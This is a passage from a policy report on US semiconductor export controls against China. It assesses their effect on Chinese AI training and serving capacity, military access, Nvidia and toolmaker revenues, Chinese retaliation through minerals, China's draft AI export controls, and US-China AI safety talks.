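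Supporters of the controls can overuse this argument, though. If they take a small gap to mean only that the effects are late, and a large gap to mean that the controls work, no result could count against the controls. The coming year should be a fairer test than the last three, because Huawei's foreign memory is running out, large rentals now need licences, and American AI companies moved in November to block distillation. If Chinese models are still only six months behind at the end of 2027, it will be much harder to argue that the shortage of chips affects the quality of the best models.

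Even a wider gap would have more than one explanation. If distillation and rentals stop at the same time, their effects will be hard to separate. Chinese companies also have less to spend. According to Epoch AI, the six leading Chinese AI firms earn about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they might have bought far fewer chips than their American rivals even without the controls.

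### Training

Chinese companies can train large models on Chinese chips, but slowly. Meituan, a food-delivery company, said it had trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 of them. The usual estimate of the work involved is six operations for each active parameter and each token of training text:

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations

Cunningham calculates that the main run would have taken about 33 days, but Meituan published neither the running time nor how much of the chips' speed it achieved. The memory limits Meituan described suggest that it used older chips of the Ascend 910B class. Independent tests place the model well below the best models.

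According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its planned R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips.

Cunningham estimates that a training run the size of Kimi K3's would take 49 days on 50,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs and five days on the same number of Nvidia's GB300s. The final run may use only a fifth of the computing power that goes into developing a model, with the rest going to experiments and smaller versions. A laboratory with slower chips can therefore test fewer ideas in a year, even if it eventually trains the model it wants. Cunningham thinks that 50,000 to 100,000 chips of the 950 class, available for most of a year, could support a full development programme on this scale. That would take between a sixth and a third of the 950DTs Huawei is likely to make in 2026, so China could run only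 a few such programmes.

### Serving users

The H100e figures understate China's capacity to run models. The H20s that count as only 224,000 H100e have as much combined memory bandwidth as about 1.8 million H100s. Huawei's chips also compare better at running models than at training them. Cunningham estimates that a GB300 does the work of about three Ascend 950DTs when serving users and eight to ten when training.

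DeepSeek's 16,000 Huawei chips could probably process 11–17 trillion tokens a day if most of them ran its smaller V4 Flash model, or 3–5 trillion if most ran the larger V4 Pro. Cunningham puts demand from DeepSeek's paying customers at 3–10 trillion tokens a day, not counting its free chatbot. The company could therefore meet its current demand, but it would have trouble giving everyone its best model.

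The chip shortage limits growth because serving more users takes more chips, even though the model needs no further training. According to the American Enterprise Institute study, Chinese chip production is only 1–2% of the capacity of the American-led industry, far too little for Chinese laboratories to serve users worldwide. Alibaba's forecast of slower cloud growth is consistent with this shortage.

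Running models may also become more important for research. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* puts recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, at the centre of the debate over the controls. If models do more to design their successors, a laboratory that cannot run many copies will also fall behind in developing new models.

### Military uses

A chip shortage that slows Alibaba may hardly affect the Chinese army. Barnett points out that a model can take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and then run on a few, and the army can download open-weight models that someone else has trained. It could also claim priority in using the chips already in China. One per cent of the computing power inside the country is equivalent to about 18,000 H100 chips, which could repeat the training of Llama 3.1 in about two months at 40% of their theoretical speed.

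The Georgetown study of military purchasing records predates the country-wide controls, and the later evidence consists mostly of small purchases. In January 2024, Reuters found public tenders showing that military bodies, state institutes and universities had kept buying banned Nvidia chips in small batches. The Harbin Institute of Technology, which is on the Entity List, bought six A100s in May 2023 to train a model. A military unit in Wuxi sought three A100s in October 2023 and one H100 in January 2024.

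These records show that the controls did not cut the military off completely, but not how many chips it has. Secret programmes do not publish tenders, a tender does not prove that chips were delivered, and a military laboratory that rents from a civilian cloud company may never buy a chip. Inspections add little information because, according to the Congressional Research Service, BIS has struggled to check even licensed users in China.

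Larger claims have weaker support. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary on congressional testimony by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, asserts that Chinese businesses and the Chinese military have $10 billion of restricted Nvidia chips. At the prices in the Super Micro-linked case, that would be about 560,000 H100e, near Epoch's median estimate for all smuggling. But the commentary does not give the military's share, which is what matters here.

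The controls could still hold back China's military in two ways. Some of its work, such as analysing video from thousands of drones, constantly needs a lot of computing power. And if it adapts commercial models, those models will be weaker when commercial laboratories fall behind. Both effects are plausible, but no one has published a measurement of either.

### What China would have had without the controls

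None of these estimates shows how many chips China would have without the controls, which depends mostly on what its companies would have bought. Nvidia said in late 2023 that China and other restricted places had recently provided 20–25% of its data-centre revenue. If Chinese companies had bought 20% of the world's 20 million H100e, they would have had 4 million. They actually had access to about 1.9 million H100e of foreign chips, including legal, smuggled and rented ones. On that assumption, the controls cut their access by about half.

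American spending on data centres has grown so fast since 2023 that China's share would probably have fallen even without the controls. If it had fallen to 10%, Chinese companies would have bought the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100s, about as many as they obtained with the controls in place. In that case the controls mainly changed how they obtained the chips. That would still have been a handicap, because smuggled chips are expensive, come without Nvidia's support and are hard to assemble into large clusters, and the owners of rented chips can cut off access.

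The controls on memory and foundries may have had a clearer effect than the ban on finished chips. Without them, Huawei could have ordered its processors openly from TSMC and bought as much high-bandwidth memory as it could afford. Its output in 2026 depends on a dwindling stockpile of foreign memory. This is strong evidence that those controls limit production, but it doesn't show how many more chips Huawei would have made without them.

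The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argues that American exports would add to China's computing power without replacing Chinese chips, because Huawei cannot meet domestic demand. This was probably true in 2025. Since Beijing began limiting H200 purchases in 2026, lifting an American restriction no longer guarantees that chips will reach China. The American controls may have strengthened Beijing's preference for Chinese chips. If so, they contributed indirectly to the 2026 shortage.

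## Lost sales, Chinese substitution and retaliation

When controls push Chinese companies towards Huawei and other domestic suppliers, American and allied companies lose customers. This is Nvidia and ASML's main argument against the controls. Chip designers and toolmakers spend heavily on research, which sales in China help fund. When a foreign supplier has to leave the market, a Chinese competitor gains buyers it could not have won on quality, and their money and complaints help it improve. Eventually it may sell abroad too, and the United States could lose the technical lead it was trying to protect.

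Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. ASML's finance chief has made a similar argument about lithography machines. Both companies would profit from looser controls, but people outside the industry share some of their worries. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, which covers events up to late 2023, warned that lost market share "could well undermine the competitiveness of U.S. firms". Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found in 2024 that when Washington restricted a Chinese company, the share prices of its American suppliers fell by about 2.5% on average. They put the combined loss in market value at $130 billion and saw no sign that the suppliers had found other customers to make up for the lost business. However, share prices reflect only what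 investors expect, and the AI boom has since given many chip companies more orders than they can fill.

### Toolmakers' sales in China

Sales figures for chipmaking equipment do not show the damage that critics predicted. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, from late 2024, compares revenue from China with revenue from elsewhere at the six largest toolmakers. At the three American companies (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA), revenue from China grew faster than revenue from elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024 (the 2024 figure is an estimate). ASML, Tokyo Electron and Advantest, a Japanese maker of testing equipment, also did better in China than elsewhere.

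Chinese chipmakers would probably have made some of the purchases in this boom later anyway. CSIS thinks they brought orders forward because they expected tighter controls. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and ASM, a Dutch maker of deposition equipment, told investors that Chinese purchases would probably fall soon because customers were struggling to "digest" what they had already bought. China's share of ASML's revenue has since fallen from more than a third in 2024 to about a fifth in 2026, although strong sales elsewhere would also lower the share.

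Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, told analysts in 2024 that the company forecasts worldwide demand for wafers and that it doesn't matter which country makes them. If a Taiwanese plant makes the advanced chips that a Chinese plant would have made, ASML sells its machines in Taiwan instead. CSIS concludes that the controls changed which machines China bought and where the advanced ones went, but probably not total demand. But this shift in demand protects a toolmaker only as long as chip plants keep buying foreign machines. When a Chinese plant switches to Chinese etching equipment, Lam Research loses a customer without gaining one in Taiwan. The long-term cost depends on how fast Chinese toolmakers improve.

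Some early US controls gave American companies a reason to manufacture abroad. The controls covered only machines shipped from the United States, so companies could legally avoid them by shipping from elsewhere. In 2020, KLA's chief executive told investors that a new rule would affect the tools the company made in California. KLA also had plants in Israel and Singapore.

CSIS divided the three American toolmakers' equipment sales in China by recorded US exports of such equipment to China. The ratio was 1.1 in 2016, 1.6 in 2021 and 3.1 in 2024, which suggests that by 2024 about two-thirds of what these companies sold in China came from factories outside the United States. The wider foreign direct product rule has since weakened the incentive to move production abroad. But industry sources told CSIS that Chinese customers now require suppliers to ship from outside the United States and remove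 American citizens from their supply chains.

### Nvidia's revenue

Nvidia's sales in China grew under the controls, from $5.8 billion in the year to January 2023 to $17.1 billion in the year to January 2025, according to its annual reports. Sales elsewhere grew faster, so China's share of the total fell from 21% to 13%.

Nvidia's chip sales to China fell steeply later. Licensed sales there made up only about 2% of its revenue in the quarter to 25 October 2026, and then stopped.

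Even so, Nvidia's quarterly revenue doubled from a year earlier, to $115.8 billion. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders that quarter, three times its operating expenses, which include research. These figures make it hard to argue that lost Chinese sales have left Nvidia short of money for research. Huang estimated in 2025 that the Chinese market could be worth about $50 billion a year to the company, or $12.5 billion a quarter. Nvidia's revenue grew by more than that, $19.6 billion, between the last two quarters.

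Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said on 1 December that demand still exceeded supply despite the new export controls, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026). While the shortage lasts, a chip that Nvidia cannot sell to Alibaba can go to another buyer.

But the shortage may not last. In *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Tao and Chi (2026) quote Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms expert, as saying the next round of orders would depend on how much customers earn from AI. In a slump, the loss of Chinese buyers would hurt Nvidia much more. The greater long-term danger for the company is that Huawei will use a protected home market to become a serious rival abroad. So far Huawei has struggled to meet demand in China, which leaves it few chips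 to export.

### Chinese toolmakers before and after the controls

Supporters of the controls reply that China was already trying to replace foreign suppliers. A national science plan called for self-sufficiency in semiconductor technology in 2006. A technical roadmap from 2015 set targets for particular machines:

- By 2020, Chinese companies should supply half the equipment for 90–32-nanometre production.
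- By 2025, they should supply 30% of the equipment for 20–14-nanometre production and make immersion lithography machines.
- By 2030, they should make extreme ultraviolet machines.

CSIS dates the modern era of US chip controls to April 2018, when Washington cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company. The 2015 targets therefore cannot have been a reaction to those controls. But CSIS has evidence that US pressure made China pursue its existing ambition faster. In 2019 Yangtze Memory, worried by what had happened to ZTE, began a campaign to remove American technology from its production, even though no significant US controls applied to it at that point. More than 800 people from the company and its suppliers worked on the campaign full-time.

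CSIS accepts that the controls made Chinese leaders and companies want local equipment more, but argues that demand alone does not enable China to make it. Until October 2022, Chinese toolmakers could generally still buy American parts and hire American experts. The early controls therefore gave them more motivated customers without taking away their foreign help, which was a poor combination for the United States. Later controls also restricted access to those parts and experts.

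Research spending at eight large listed Chinese toolmakers fits this account. It has grown very quickly since 2015, but growth has slowed somewhat since 2021. If the 2022 controls had set off a boom, growth should have sped up. CSIS is cautious about this evidence, because stockpiling foreign machines could also have slowed the growth of domestic toolmakers. The figures also leave out Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries, which publish no accounts and may be among the biggest spenders.

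In 2023 Chinese toolmakers supplied 9.6% of the chipmaking equipment bought in China, measured by value, and 3.2% worldwide. Bernstein, an equity research firm, put the domestic share at 15%. Almost all of this equipment was for older chips. After 17 years of official support for self-sufficiency, most Chinese chipmakers still bought foreign machines when they could, which suggests that subsidies alone had not persuaded them to switch. This makes the critics' worry about controls more plausible, because a ban takes away the machines these chipmakers preferred.

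The 2023 figures are also out of date. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese officials were requiring chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers. The American controls gave Beijing a good argument for this quota, but it also protects Chinese toolmakers from competition with foreign machines that Washington still allows companies to sell, so lifting the controls would not remove it.

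Open trade has not prevented substitution in some other industries. The United States never controlled the equipment for making silicon solar cells, and China now dominates both the cells and the equipment. Tesla opened a factory in Shanghai and helped local suppliers improve, and those suppliers now also sell to its Chinese competitors. But solar equipment is much simpler than chipmaking equipment, and CSIS itself warns against using such cases to predict what would have happened without controls.

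CSIS also compares selling AI chips to China with selling it nuclear submarines. The Chinese navy would buy the submarines, copy them and keep funding its own shipyards. American shipbuilders would earn more, but nobody would expect their lead to grow. The comparison is weakened by the fact that AI chip customers write software for a particular maker's chips, which makes it expensive to change supplier.

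### Selling weaker chips to keep China dependent

Some American officials want to use the difficulty of switching from Nvidia's chips to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that the United States should sell Chinese developers enough to get them "addicted" to American technology. Most AI developers write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and have to rewrite and retest much of their code to move to Huawei's chips. Each year of Nvidia sales adds to the code that would need rewriting and denies Huawei revenue and experience.

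Chinese developers seem to prefer Nvidia's chips. DeepSeek returned to them after trying Huawei's, and H200 servers have sold at high prices on the unofficial market. But the argument that sales keep China dependent on American chips holds only if these companies can choose what they buy. Beijing has limited their purchases of American chips and steered them towards Chinese ones for running models. This division suits China well because its laboratories get Nvidia chips for the work that Huawei's chips do worst, while Huawei keeps the customers it needs to improve.

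Dependence is also hard to use as leverage, because it gives Washington power over Chinese companies only if Washington might cut them off. Yangtze Memory's campaign shows how a company reacts to that possibility. Few Chinese executives would rely on a promise of steady supply after the ZTE case and the reversals over the H20.

The argument was probably stronger before Chinese companies began moving their software. In September 2026 Huawei said that CANN, its counterpart to CUDA, had moved to community-driven open-source development. Xiang told Tao and Chi that as more developers adapt their programs to domestic chips, Nvidia could face tougher competition in China even if the United States eased its restrictions. Switching costs would then discourage developers from returning to Nvidia.

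The two CSIS papers disagree about how much the controls cost American industry, but neither predicts that the old trade will return. The earlier one says there is "no way back", partly because Chinese buyers no longer see the United States as a reliable supplier. The later one goes further, saying that no American policy could persuade China to give up its goal of replacing foreign equipment. That is plausible for the government, but companies may be more flexible because they also care about price and quality. More sales could still slow their switch to Chinese suppliers where Beijing allowed the purchases.

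### Limits on minerals and the truce of November 2025

China's early retaliation targeted particular companies and materials. In May 2023 it barred operators of key infrastructure from buying memory chips from the American company Micron. In July it announced licence requirements for exports of gallium and germanium, which manufacturers use in some chips. The next month Intel abandoned its $5.4 billion purchase of the Israeli chipmaker Tower Semiconductor after failing to get approval from Chinese regulators, as CSIS recounts.

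In December 2024, the day after the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory, China's commerce ministry issued two tougher measures. One bans exports of dual-use items to American military users. The other, according to People's Daily Online's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026), in principle stops exports to the United States of dual-use items related to gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials. It also tightens checks on graphite.

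Rare earths gave China more leverage. Manufacturers need these metals for the strong magnets in cars, weapons and factory equipment, and China refines most of the world's supply. China introduced export controls on some of them in April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, so the American chip controls were not the only cause. By July, China had used its rare earth controls to gain relief from American controls on chip-design software.

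The pattern repeated that autumn on a larger scale. In September BIS extended the Entity List to affiliates of listed companies. In October China expanded its rare-earth controls and added controls on some industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology. Under the new rules, a foreign-made product could need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of its value. This was much like the American foreign direct product rule. Presidents Trump and Xi then met in South Korea, and in November both governments suspended their latest measures for a year.

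The United States has since extended the suspension of its rule, according to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026), and China has extended the suspension of its controls, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). China's ban on exports to American military users remains in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

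| Measure | Adopted | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US rule on affiliates of listed companies | September 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| China's wider rare-earth controls | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| China's ban on dual-use exports to US military users | December 2024 | In force |

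The truce has benefited China by keeping the affiliates rule out of force. Trump's remark about Megaspeed suggests that fear of retaliation may also have slowed American enforcement. But China's pressure has not removed the country-wide chip controls, and BIS still issued the remote-access rule a week after Beijing extended its rare-earth suspension.

China threatened countermeasures against that rule days before another meeting between Xi and Trump, according to *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026). A week later, its commerce ministry extended the suspension of its gallium ban anyway. Zhou Mi, a Chinese trade researcher, told Global Times that this showed "continued goodwill and flexibility". But the extension is for only two months, while the original suspension was for a year. It ends eight days after the public comment period on the American rule, so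 China can restore the ban soon after learning whether BIS is likely to back down.

A Chinese ban on gallium exports gives other countries a reason to build their own refineries, just as American controls give Chinese chipmakers a reason to buy Chinese machines. Refineries take years to build, though, so China can probably threaten such bans several more times before the threat loses much of its force.

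### China's draft controls on AI technology

On 16 October 2026 China proposed its own export controls on 40 technologies, of which 23 are in AI, 12 in solar and five in biomedicine. The draft would ban exports of 14 and restrict the other 26, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

China's draft rules would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents designed for national defence or critical infrastructure, according to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026), an Associated Press report. The government could also restrict exports of models with certain world-leading capabilities or at least two trillion parameters, a size that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed. The draft also covers some designs for AI processors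 and memory chips.

The exemptions are generous. Foreign customers could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, and the controls would not cover technology already published as open source or in academic papers. New open-source releases and Chinese companies running their own computing centres abroad would get simplified licensing, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The public could comment until 15 November. In the meantime, exporters must register certain transfers.

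There is little evidence that the draft is retaliation for the chip controls. The simplest explanation is that China now has AI technology it wants to protect. The draft came out a month before the remote-access rule, and Yicai Global describes it as routine and not directed at any country. The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse, including by systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told PBS News that the draft could be a response to Western countries' sovereignty requirements for AI and other technologies. Reuters had reported in July that officials were discussing limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models.

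The draft could still make trade harder for Chinese companies. Alibaba might need Beijing's permission to install a very large model in a Malaysian data centre, and the data centre might need an American licence to rent Alibaba the chips. The United States has also tried restricting access to models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most powerful models, but it later lifted the restrictions.

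### Containment and AI safety talks

China's government regards the controls as an attempt to hold the country back. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said in November that the United States had "overstretched the concept of national security" and was unjustifiably suppressing China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua. The commerce ministry asked Washington to settle differences through consultation, in a statement published by Global Times.

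American officials have given China some reason to think so. Former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, for example, promised not to let it catch up. A change in policy on chipmaking equipment also supports the Chinese view. For decades the United States let China buy better machines as technology advanced, with a delay of several years. CSIS says the Biden administration signalled it would end this "sliding scale", which would let the gap between Chinese and foreign plants widen.

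The US government can answer that a policy of general containment would look different. Chinese plants are still allowed to buy most equipment for making ordinary chips, which is one reason toolmakers sold so much there, and in 2026 Washington was willing to license a capable AI chip that Beijing mostly kept out. China also cites national security in its own draft controls. The US controls are therefore limited to part of the economy, but within advanced AI, commercial companies such as Alibaba and Tencent bear much of the burden, and protecting an American lead differs from containing China mostly in wording.

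This matters for AI safety because a government that feels contained may see any proposed limit on AI as another way to keep it behind. It may also refuse to discuss accidents or dangerous capabilities with a rival that could use the information against it.

So far the controls have not stopped the two governments from talking. They have agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 they set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents involving advanced AI, according to AsiaOne. Those talks were making progress in October when China published its draft. Nobody can say whether the talks would have gone further without the controls. They have also dealt with fairly easy matters, since neither country has to slow its research to report an incident.

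An agreement to limit the training of powerful models would be much harder to reach. China would have to accept limits while it was behind, and might ask for more chips in return. Supporters of the controls can reply that a larger lead would give American laboratories time for safety work without fear of being overtaken. But the laboratories also compete with one another, so they might not use the time that way. Location checks on chips could help verify an agreement on training, but China would be unlikely to trust a system designed by the United States alone.
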